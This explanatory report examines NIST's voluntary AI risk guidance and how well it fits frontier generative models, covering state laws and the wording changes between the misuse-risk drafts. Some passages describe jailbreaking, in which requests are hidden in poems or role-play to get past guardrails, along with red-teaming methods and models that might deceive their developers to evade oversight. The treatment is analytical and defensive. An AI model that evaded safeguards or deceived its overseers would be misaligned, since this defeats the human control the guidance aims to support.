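# NIST's voluntary AI risk guidance and frontier generative AI

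## What has NIST published on AI risk, and what force does it have?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It maintains the country's measurement standards, including official time and instrument calibration, and publishes technical guidance that companies and public bodies use in fields such as cybersecurity. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI model or fine a company for ignoring its advice.

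Three NIST documents cover risks of foundation models, also called general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and which people can adapt to many tasks. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, covers all types of AI. The Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST AI 800-1 (here called "the misuse-risk draft") addresses deliberate misuse of powerful models. It exists in two drafts, from July 2024 and January 2025. All three documents are voluntary. They matter most, and are most disputed, when applied to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

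### Why the framework is voluntary

Congress decided that NIST's AI risk framework would be voluntary before NIST began writing it. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation act, directed NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework", as the law firm Wiley noted in *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists other tasks from the same act, including support for technical standards and for ways to test training data for bias. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 repeated the call for a framework. Neither law gave NIST the power to make anyone use it.

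Organisations can choose whether to use NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and which parts of it to adopt. The framework states that its suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that an organisation may select some parts and leave others. There is no minimum set. A company can truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF whether it has adopted a handful of items or all of them, which makes the statement "we follow NIST" hard to interpret without more detail.

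NIST also calls the process behind the framework "consensus-driven". It began in late July 2021, when NIST published a request for information in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, with comments due by 19 August. The first of three workshops ran from 19 to 21 October. In December NIST (2021) published a short concept paper outlining what the framework might contain, and took comments until late January. The first full draft followed on 17 March 2022. NIST held a second workshop at the end of that month and took comments on the draft until 29 April. The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), is dated 18 August. Version 1.0 came out on 26 January 2023. By then NIST had received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations.

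NIST decided what to keep in the *AI Risk Management Framework* after consulting others. Its engagement page for the framework says that it sought out companies, government agencies, academics and non-profit groups representing civil society and consumers, and that it "considered all suggestions". NIST does not describe a vote or a sign-off by participants, though the word "consensus" can suggest either. Outsiders had many chances to object, but a company's comments on a draft do not commit it to the final text.

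OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the second draft of the AI RMF and two months before the final version, so almost all of the public discussion that shaped the framework took place before generative AI reached a mass audience.

### Govern, Map, Measure, Manage

The working part of the AI RMF, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions, divided into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a condition that a well-run organisation should meet, but most do not specify how to meet it. The easiest way to see what the subcategories involve is to follow one case, such as a bank that wants to offer its customers a chatbot.

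*Govern* covers the whole organisation's policies, lines of responsibility and habits. Under subcategory Govern 2.3, the bank's executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI, rather than leaving them entirely to the engineering team. NIST treats Govern as running through the other three functions and expects most users to start with it.

*Map* sets out the context of one system. The bank writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it, what could go wrong and who might be harmed. Subcategory Map 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance means how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its objectives. The bank has to set and record that level, and NIST does not specify what it should be. By the end of this stage, the bank should know enough to make a first decision on whether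 to go ahead.

*Measure* covers testing and tracking. Under subcategory Measure 1.1, the bank should choose metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and document any risk that it will not or cannot measure. This documentation is important for frontier models because there is no reliable test for some of their risks.

In *Manage*, the bank acts on the results by ranking the risks, deciding how to treat each one, and planning for failures. Under subcategory Manage 2.4, it needs working mechanisms and named people to override or switch off a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use.

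After Govern and Map, the bank may do Measure and Manage in either order, and NIST expects it to repeat the functions as the system and its uses change. The same 72 subcategories apply to a chatbot, a model that sorts job applications and one that steers a drone. NIST provides for profiles because the functions are so general.

A profile applies the framework to a particular situation. NIST describes a use-case profile as an implementation of the framework's functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A hospital could write one for diagnostic software. Cross-sectoral profiles cover a technology or activity common to many industries, and the 2023 text already gave the use of large language models as an example. Organisations can write their own profiles, and NIST has invited them to share the results. NIST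 also writes profiles, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for one on AI in critical infrastructure.

### Two documents under Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. One of its provisions directed NIST to produce guidance on generative AI. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* announced five products in response on 26 July 2024, two of which are relevant here.

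The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) was one of the finished documents. NIST had published a draft for comment on 29 April. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, describe it as a cross-sectoral profile and companion resource "pursuant to" the executive order. It centres on 12 risks, such as a lower barrier to cyberattacks and the tendency of models to state falsehoods with confidence, and suggests just over 200 actions to address them, each tied to a part of the AI RMF. It is intended for the same broad group that uses the framework, including both companies that train models and those that only buy access to them.

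The misuse-risk draft has a much narrower readership. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body within NIST, wrote it for developers of dual-use foundation models, meaning those that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The harms NIST named include offensive cyber operations, sexual abuse imagery and the development of biological weapons. Comments on the first draft closed on 9 September 2024. This is the NIST text that bears most directly on frontier models, and the only one of the three documents that NIST issued as a draft without a final version alongside.

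The two 2024 texts have a weaker legal basis than the AI RMF. Congress ordered the framework by statute, and only Congress can withdraw that order. The 2024 texts came from a president's order, which the next president could cancel without Congress.

### How voluntary text acquires legal weight

Shortly after the AI RMF came out, Andrew Burt, a lawyer and co-founder of the law firm BNH.ai, told the news outlet Datanami that the framework's voluntary status was part of its advantage, and added, "I think it's going to set the standard" (AIwire, 2023). The article's writer judged that the framework lacked the force of law and would probably never have it. Both could be right, because other people can attach legal consequences to a document that has none of its own.

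Voluntary guidance can gain legal force in several ways, the most familiar being negligence law. When somebody sues over an injury, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and well-known guidance from a government agency is evidence of what a careful company would have done. A customer can also require its supplier by contract to follow the AI RMF. Finally, legislatures can write the guidance into statute, and states have done so to varying degrees.

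Texas has gone furthest towards rewarding use of the Generative AI Profile. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting people to harm themselves or others. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A defendant that substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Profile, or with another recognised risk management framework, has a defence if it also discovers its own violation through an internal review process. Because most of the act's prohibitions depend on the company's intent, the defence has little to do with the harms that other people might cause with a frontier model.

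Older summaries cite a Colorado law that has since been repealed. The state's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, covered AI used in consequential decisions such as hiring and lending. It offered a defence to companies that found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF or a comparable framework. Nobody used that defence, because the act was "never implemented", as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. On 14 May 2026 the state repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Companies must comply with the new law from 1 January 2027. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have pressed the attorney general to revisit his proposed rules for it, partly because they see too little time to prepare.

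California took a different approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, and its heaviest duties fall on those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. This requirement does not single out NIST or oblige a developer to adopt any particular standard, but if a developer commits in its published framework to a practice that NIST recommends, breaking that commitment can bring a civil penalty.

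Of the three states, only California regulates frontier developers specifically, and its law does not require them to follow NIST's text. The federal government has turned against state AI laws that it regards as obstacles, and AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* records an executive order to that effect in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court.

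### What has changed since January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a new order calling for a review of everything agencies had done under the old one. The AI RMF still had its legal basis in the 2020 act. The Generative AI Profile had been written under the revoked order, but it was still available on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page in 2026. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The handbook describes the new mission as a shift toward standards, national security and competitiveness.

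The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan keeps NIST involved in AI risk, giving it a good deal of work that includes evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. It also recommends revising the AI RMF to eliminate references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to a NIST notice above the framework's online *Executive Summary*. The law firm Paul Hastings places this recommendation in the part of the plan about protecting free speech and American values in frontier AI.

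NIST's notice mentions only these deletions. The clearest target in the current text is Govern 3, the category on prioritising diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. The edit could leave the four functions unchanged. Misinformation is more prominent in the Generative AI Profile, where it is among the 12 risks, but the instruction names only the AI RMF. If NIST also applied the change to the Profile, the Texas defence would change too, because it refers to the latest version.

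Through the summer of 2026, NIST stated on its website that "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised", and version 1.0 was still the one available. The agency had already planned to formally review the framework by 2028, with input from the AI community.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that changes only terminology, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By the next day NIST had changed the title of its AI topic page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*, and in November NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against "SI systems". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* says the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The AI Risk Management Framework still appears under its old name on the retitled page.

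## What does NIST say the framework and its Generative AI Profile can and cannot do?

In section 4 of the AI RMF, NIST lists nine benefits that it expects users to see. One is an explicit process for making "go/no-go" decisions about commissioning or deploying a system. Others include clear documentation of results, more capacity for testing, and better sharing of information about risks and common pitfalls within and between organisations.

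All nine benefits concern how an organisation works. For example, a bank that uses the framework should know who approved its chatbot and why. NIST does not list fewer accidents among the benefits, although it writes in section 1 that managing risks effectively "can lead to more trustworthy AI systems".

### The case for flexible guidance

Appendix D lists ten attributes that guided NIST's work on the framework. The seventh is that the framework should offer a catalogue of outcomes and approaches instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements". This is partly because NIST also wanted it to apply to any AI technology, work under any country's laws and fit into organisations' existing risk management. It would be hard to write detailed rules that met those aims. For example, some systems need close human oversight, while NIST notes in Appendix C that a model for improving video compression may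 need none.

NIST also argues in section 1.1 that flexibility matters most when a technology's effects are hard to foresee and its applications are still changing. Frontier AI fits this description well.

Because the framework is flexible, outsiders have little to check. A company satisfies subcategory Map 1.5 equally well by documenting a very lax risk tolerance or a strict one.

### The limits NIST states

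In section 1.2.2, NIST says it sets no level of acceptable risk because the right level depends heavily on the application and is likely to change over time. It says organisations should follow any limits that their sector, profession or regulator has already established, and where none exist they "should define reasonable risk tolerance". Developers of frontier models have far fewer established rules to draw on than banks, which have long-standing rules about lending and fraud.

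Another difficulty with the definition is that it ties risk tolerance to an organisation's own objectives, while residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, directly affects users and communities, as NIST notes in section 1.2.3. If somebody uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer suffers only part of the harm, so its willingness to take risks is a poor guide to how much risk the hospital should face.

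NIST also accepts that where the problem of setting risk tolerances remains unsolved, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". NIST gives no examples, but a model that might help people make weapons seems a fair candidate, since there is no agreement on how much of that risk is acceptable.

In section 1.2.4, NIST states that using the AI RMF alone will not give an organisation the suitable lines of accountability, culture and incentives that risk management needs to work. It adds that risk management needs commitment from senior leaders, and that an industry may need to change its culture. A company racing a competitor to release a model loses money if it delays, and a well-documented risk process does not reduce that loss.

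In section 1.2.1, NIST reports a lack of consensus on reliable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. It says that metrics can oversimplify, that people can game them, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. NIST also warns that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not show whether the risk is high or low. These points are in some tension with Appendix D, which lists metrics among the things the framework should offer.

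In Appendix B of the AI RMF, NIST lists ways in which AI differs from ordinary software. One is that it is harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail, because they have emergent properties, which are abilities or behaviours that appear without being designed. NIST also says there that guidance published before the AI RMF could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI". NIST published its own detailed attempt to do so, the Generative AI Profile, 18 months after the AI RMF.

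### Who decides when to stop

The AI RMF's strongest statement, in section 1.2.3, is that development and deployment of a system that presents unacceptable risk "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks adequately. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: serious damage is about to happen, people are already suffering severe harm, or "catastrophic risks are present". The third matters most for frontier models because it can apply even when no one has been hurt and no harm is imminent.

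NIST leaves the organisation to decide whether to proceed with developing or deploying a system, and Govern 2.3 makes its executives responsible for that decision. Manage 1.1 calls for this decision but does not name who makes it. Measure 1.3 calls for involving internal experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors", so a company can meet it without consulting outsiders. NIST defines risk as a combination of likelihood and severity but gives no threshold at which a risk becomes catastrophic.

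A developer could therefore continue training a model that outside experts considered catastrophically dangerous, and still say that it followed the AI RMF, as long as its executives disagreed with those experts. This arrangement is defensible, since NIST is not a regulator and could hardly give itself the authority to decide. The developer also usually knows more than anyone else about an unreleased model, though it has the most to lose from stopping.

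The sentence also carries less weight because it is in the explanatory first part of the document and none of the 72 subcategories in the Core repeats it. Manage 1.3 lists accepting a high-priority risk as one possible response. A company that worked only from the Core would find plenty of guidance on deciding whether to proceed, but no statement that it should stop when risks are catastrophic.

### Why general-purpose models fit the method badly

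In section 3 of the AI RMF, NIST tells users to balance trustworthiness qualities such as safety, privacy and explainability according to the system's "context of use", which covers who will use it, where and for what. Under Map 1.1, an organisation documents the system's intended purposes, its types of users and the settings in which it will operate. Under Map 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems.

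This suits a bank planning a customer chatbot. It suits the developer of the underlying model much less well, because the same model may also write software, summarise medical notes and tutor schoolchildren, all for customers the developer has never met. NIST acknowledges in section 1.2.4 that developers often lack information about how others may use a system. The bank knows the setting but relies on the developer for facts about the model, and NIST warns in section 1.2.1 that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk. NIST says everyone involved shares responsibility, but this does not settle who should do what.

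The gravest risks are the hardest to identify from a model's intended uses, because no developer would list an attack on a power grid as a purpose and no honest customer would plan one. NIST does expect organisations to anticipate risks from unintended uses, but nearly all dangerous uses of a general-purpose model are unintended. The developer needs to know what anyone could do with the model, and can find out only by testing its abilities directly.

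### What the Profile adds

Autio and colleagues organize the Generative AI Profile around the technology rather than a particular use. They describe 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggest one way of grouping them. Data privacy has its own row below because they place it in all three groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Faults in the model or system | Confabulation (confident falsehoods); dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenisation; value chain and component integration (opaque or poorly vetted third-party parts) |
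| Misuse by people | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities; information security, including cyberattacks; information integrity, including disinformation; obscene, degrading or abusive content; human-AI configuration, such as over-reliance on a system |
| Effects on society | Environmental impacts; intellectual property |
| All three | Data privacy |

Section 3 of the Profile attaches suggested actions to subcategories of the AI RMF. The codes show where each one belongs: GV-1.3-002 is the second action under Govern 1.3, the subcategory on how much risk management a system needs. Some subcategories have no actions, and organisations decide which of the others apply to them. Three actions under Govern 1.3 are especially relevant to frontier models:

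- **GV-1.3-002:** set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, and review them when deciding whether to approve deployment.
- **GV-1.3-003:** before developing highly capable models, prepare a test plan and a response policy for periodic evaluations of CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities.
- **GV-1.3-007:** devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk.

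These actions partly solve the problem of context. A developer can carry out GV-1.3-003 before it has any customers, because the tests concern what the model can do. But the Generative AI Profile does not set a threshold, name a test that a model should pass or specify what the response policy should contain. Two developers could therefore both follow GV-1.3-002 and release models with very different levels of risk.

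The Profile's guidance on stopping work is also milder than the AI RMF's. GV-1.3-006 reuses the three examples of unacceptable risk from section 1.2.3 of the AI RMF but changes the last from "catastrophic risks are present" to "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording covers more cases because the risk only has to be possible. However, the AI RMF says that work should cease, whereas GV-1.3-006 recommends that the organisation re-evaluate its risk tolerance and GV-1.3-007 adds a plan for halting.

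The Generative AI Profile also still addresses context of use. It asks organisations to document the expected and acceptable context, with help from experts in the relevant field (MP-1.1-002). It also suggests warning systems that detect when people use a system in a new area where earlier assumptions may no longer hold (MP-4.1-008). These systems sensibly extend the old method, but they deal with an unexpected use only after it has begun.

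### What the Profile leaves out

The Profile's suggested actions mainly address four "primary considerations": governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (the record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed). The remit of the public working group that NIST consulted was limited to these four. The focus shows, for example, in Measure 1.1, the subcategory on choosing metrics, where five of the nine actions mention provenance or the origin of content and one mentions cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities.

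Autio and colleagues write in appendix section A.1.4 that current testing methods "may be inadequate", that organisations may apply them unsystematically, and that they may not match the conditions of real use. For example, a high score on a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that a model will be reliable in that profession. Attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules may not assess its reliability systematically either. Until better methods are available, they suggest supplementing the current ones with field tests and feedback from users and affected groups. The thresholds in GV-1.3-002 of the same document therefore depend on measurements that may be inadequate.

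The third restriction is that the Profile covers only risks for which evidence existed when NIST wrote it, and excludes "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. This keeps the guidance focused on what organisations can observe. Autio and colleagues say that future updates may add more risks.

NIST did not apply the rule strictly. The Profile's account of CBRN risk in section 2.1 begins with what generative AI may make possible "in the future". It then cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered, and notes that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond existing tools. NIST listed this risk first, although it was at least partly speculative by the Profile's own standard.

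### The evidence rule and offensive cyber ability

Cyberattacks are a good test of the rule because the evidence changed so much in less than two years. In section 2.9, written in 2024, Autio and colleagues noted reports that language models could already find some vulnerabilities in computer systems and write code to exploit them. They expected generative AI to lower the barriers to hacking, and thought sophisticated attackers might build AI assistants to advise them at several stages of an attack.

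On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the fault. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human steering.

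Anthropic gave a group of large technology and finance companies access to the model for defensive work, and also gave access to about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn individual flaws into working attack tools and combine them into a complete attack.

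The jump was real, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

NIST's 2024 list included automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, so its evidence rule did not cause it to miss this risk. But the Profile did not describe how far the ability might grow, from finding some flaws to constructing whole attacks with little human help. It also offers no method for projecting a documented ability forward, which is different from speculating about an unknown one. An organisation that set its safeguards by the 2024 description would have prepared for a much weaker model. NIST's remedy was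 to update the document, but the July 2024 text was still on its website in 2026.

Some of the Profile's actions fit what Anthropic did. GV-1.3-003 recommends testing for offensive cyber ability, and MG-1.3-001 suggests considering a staged release. But Anthropic's announcement does not mention NIST, so the resemblance is not evidence that the guidance influenced the decision. Anthropic also decided for itself when to relax the restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced the public release of a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work.

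### The evaluation NIST promised

NIST undertook to study whether the AI RMF makes AI systems safer. In section 4, it writes that it will evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness. It planned to develop metrics and goals for this with others and to share the results broadly. In the meantime, it encouraged organisations to evaluate their own use of the framework periodically.

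We know of no published evaluation of this kind, although one may exist. In its notice about the current revision, NIST cites the White House's AI Action Plan but no findings about effectiveness. The nine benefits in section 4 therefore remain expectations. Such a study would be difficult because organisations choose different parts of the framework, and careful organisations may be more likely to adopt it. Researchers comparing users with non-users could easily credit the framework for habits that its users already had.

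### What the 2026 proof says about fixed safeguards

NIST has publicised a theoretical result about guardrails, the filters, rules and monitoring that companies use to stop a model from producing forbidden material. Attackers write prompts to get past guardrails, a practice known as jailbreaking. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every such prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper on 14 May 2026, and NIST issued a news release about it on 9 June.

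The argument adapts a 1931 proof by the logician Kurt Gödel that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats guardrails as such a set of rules and prompts as the statements they have to judge. Defenders can add rules for the prompts they know about, but there will still be prompts the rules don't cover. Human language makes the problem worse, because an attacker can hide the same request in a poem, a role-play or a long and polite conversation.

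Vassilev's result does not give attackers a method for finding a successful prompt, or show how hard the search would be for any particular system. The formal theorem in the 2025 version concerns the length of the shortest program that could output a prompt, and Vassilev moves from there to successful jailbreaks in a single sentence. His practical case also relies on research in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

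He advises against trying to secure a system once and for all. In the NIST release, he recommends using "red teams" to search constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails continuously, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers.

Much of this agrees with the existing guidance. Vassilev describes guardrails as technical support for the AI RMF's four functions, which NIST already expects organisations to repeat, and action MS-2.6-007 in the Profile calls for regular checks on whether people can get round safety measures. The result is harder to reconcile with a go/no-go decision that assumes a developer can establish safety before launch. Under Measure 2.6, the developer demonstrates before deployment that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the developer's tolerance. If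 Vassilev is right, a demonstration that relies on guardrails can cover only the attacks people have thought of so far, and the developer must keep renewing it while the model is in use.

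## What does the draft on misuse risk ask of developers, and what followed it?

The AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile mostly leave developers to work out how other people could misuse their models. The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) focuses almost entirely on that question. It sets out seven objectives, with practices under each, that range from forecasting a model's abilities before training to publishing reports after release.

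### Which harms count

AISI's draft covers deliberate misuse and mainly advises initial developers, the companies that first train a model. They know the most about the model, can act earliest, and decide how other people first get access to it. The draft also includes a paragraph for each of eight other groups, from cloud providers and app stores to the general public, on how they can help.

The guidance applies only to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If anyone can find a dangerous recipe with a search engine, a model that repeats it adds very little. This spares developers from blame for information that is already widely available. But the existing tools include other AI models, so the baseline rises with each release, and ten successive models could add a lot of risk together even if each adds only a little.

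A footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety, which fits poorly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Under that definition, a model can qualify as dual-use, and so come under the guidance, because it permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Yet the seven objectives would cover only a person who used that ability on purpose. They would not cover harm from a model that deceived its own developers without being told to.

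### Seven difficulties AISI admits

Section 4 of the draft lists seven "key challenges" that seem to caution readers about the guidance that follows. A general-purpose model can be used in settings its developer never considered. Its dangerous abilities are hard to predict, because data, computing power and model size give only a rough indication of them. Even an accurate measurement of those abilities would not establish the risk, since an attack usually involves a series of tasks, some of which need equipment or materials that no model supplies.

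Evaluators testing a model may lack the time, money or specialist knowledge of a real attacker, and imitating one closely can be dangerous or unethical. A result on one task may not carry over to another task or to the real world. Few people have the expertise to judge chemical and biological risks, and those who do may guard some of the information closely. Safeguards are "often brittle", because rewording a request can get past them. There are also few ways to check whether they are adequate in real conditions.

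AISI states that the practices "cannot guarantee that actors will not misuse a foundation model". It adds in a footnote that current science may not allow developers to fully meet some objectives, and that the practices may then only bring them closer.

### The objectives in order

Objective 1 is to identify potential misuse risk, and much of the work comes before training. Under Practice 1.1, the developer forecasts the planned model's abilities by studying "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar abilities. It gathers evidence on how people have misused them, how useful they are for dangerous tasks and how well their safeguards have held. Then it estimates how much the new model will differ. If the forecast is uncertain, AISI suggests testing more often during development and planning for more safeguards.

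Forecasting from older models suits a developer that is catching up with its competitors, because the developer can see what similar models have done in the world. It is least useful for the most capable model, which has no close equivalent. Such a forecast would probably have understated the jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

Under Practice 1.2, developers turn the forecast into "threat profiles". Each profile names an attacker, the sequence of tasks the attacker must complete, the points where the model would help, and the resulting harm. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a foreign state would use automated vulnerability discovery differently.

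Under Practice 1.3, the developer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. To assess marginal risk, the developer compares the model with the tools attackers already have and considers whether it would make attacks cheaper, larger or more frequent. The developer also considers how many people might want to attack, and what physical barriers and public defences would still hinder them. AISI accepts estimates in words as well as numbers. It suggests that developers record how their past predictions compared with what proxy models later did. Such records would be a good check on the forecasters if many companies kept them.

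Under Objective 2, which covers planning, the developer decides which safeguards each expected ability would require and what it will do if later tests show that those safeguards are not enough. It weighs the risk against its risk tolerance, which developers set for themselves under both AISI's draft and the AI RMF.

Objective 3 is to protect the model from unauthorised access "if necessary". The main worry is theft of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and the right hardware can run the model, so account bans and usage monitoring don't work against someone who has stolen a copy. Practice 3.2 recommends limiting which employees can access the weights or requiring two people to act together, and guarding against large data transfers. It also contains the second draft's firmest instruction, which is that a developer should build a model that relies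 on secrecy for its safety only when the risk of unauthorised access "is sufficiently mitigated", and should adjust or halt development if it learns that this risk has grown.

Objective 4 covers measuring the risk of misuse. Under Practice 4.1, the developer can start with quick automated tests to rule out a dangerous ability, then use slower, more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. It should try to maximize the model's performance with better prompts, extra software or further training, because an attacker might do the same. Appendix C describes the testing options, including "uplift studies", in which people attempt a task with a model's help.

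Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. AISI recommends choosing testers for their ability to succeed, giving them a clear goal, and telling them at least as much about the model as an attacker could learn. If the testers have less time or skill than a real attacker, the developer can compensate, for example by giving them more access.

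When the real task is too dangerous to attempt, testers can use a proxy task, which should be at least as easy as causing the real harm. If a capable team fails at the proxy, similar attackers would probably fail at the real task too. Success is harder to interpret, because the team might still fail at the real task.

Objective 5 covers the decision to release. The developer puts its safeguards in place and gathers evidence that they work (5.1), then estimates the residual risk of the planned release (5.2). If it cannot manage that risk adequately, it should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed" (5.3). The developer might add safeguards, spend longer on testing or give fewer people access.

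AISI also suggests that developers consider a margin of safety in case the real risk is higher than the estimate. Estimates can be too low because attackers keep learning after a release, and a red team with two weeks cannot find everything that thousands of users will find in a year. AISI recommends considering a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, but does not suggest a size.

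Objective 6 covers the period after release. The developer should monitor for misuse, plan its responses, protect people who report problems, promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and pay bounties for reported flaws.

Objective 7 covers disclosure. Practice 7.1 calls for the developer to publish regular transparency reports on its test methods and results, its safeguards, relevant facts about the training data and how it made its deployment decisions. The developer may leave out details that would endanger the public or help attackers defeat the safeguards. This exception is sensible, but the developer itself decides what is too dangerous to publish. Practices 7.2 and 7.3 call for sharing information with other companies and reporting verified misuse to third parties such as incident databases.

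### Two developers with the same test result

The U.S. AI Safety Institute lets developers depart from its guidance at every level. They can meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. The practices are examples, and others may serve as well. The recommendations under each practice "may not be appropriate in all cases". A developer that uses a different method can document why it works at least as well. Some of this freedom is necessary because testing methods change quickly, and a fixed list from January 2025 would soon have been outdated.

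An invented example shows how much freedom developers have. Two companies, Alder and Birch, have each built a model that can help people break into computer systems. Each hires an equally skilled red team to attack a mock company network using the model with its safeguards on. Both teams succeed in 3 of 20 attempts, or 15%. Suppose, for simplicity, that each company states its risk tolerance as a success rate on this task, 20% for Alder and 10% for Birch.

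Under Practice 5.1, both companies list their safeguards and summarise identical evidence that the safeguards work. Under Practice 5.2, both plan to sell access through an online service and record the same residual risk.

Alder and Birch reach opposite decisions at Practice 5.3. Alder adds a safety margin of 3 percentage points, arrives at 18% and releases the model. It can also argue that real networks are harder to break into than the mock one. Birch is over its limit before adding any margin, so it delays the release, strengthens its safeguards and schedules another red-team exercise. Both can document how the risk compared with their own tolerance and truthfully say that they followed AISI's guidance.

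Twenty attempts are also very few. If they are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 38%. A margin wide enough to cover that range would have put Alder far over its own limit. AISI recommends accounting for uncertainty but doesn't specify a method, so the outcome can depend as much on the choice of margin as on the choice of tolerance.

If both companies published their results, an outsider could see that they had made opposite decisions from the same evidence. But Practice 7.1 does not specifically recommend publishing the risk tolerance, and the companies decided differently because their risk tolerances differed.

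### How the wording changed between drafts

The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) gave firmer guidance on the decision that Alder and Birch face.

| Subject | First draft (July 2024) | Second draft (January 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment (5.3) | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed"; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments"; if necessary, modify or delay | Weaker |
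| Thresholds (2.1) | "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable"; set a threshold for each threat profile | Match expected abilities to safeguards; consider the organisation's risk tolerance | Weaker |
| Margin of safety (5.3) | Gap between estimated risk and the organisation's tolerance | Gap between estimated risk and real-world risk | Weaker |
| Ending development (Appendix B) | It may be appropriate to "not develop the model at all" | It may be appropriate to delay development | Weaker |
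| Open-weight models | Warnings in Practice 5.1 and Appendix B | Warning in Appendix B only, with more practical advice | More precise, less prominent |
| Marginal risk | Compare the model with other tools (1.2) | Same comparison, now named and part of the scope | More precise |

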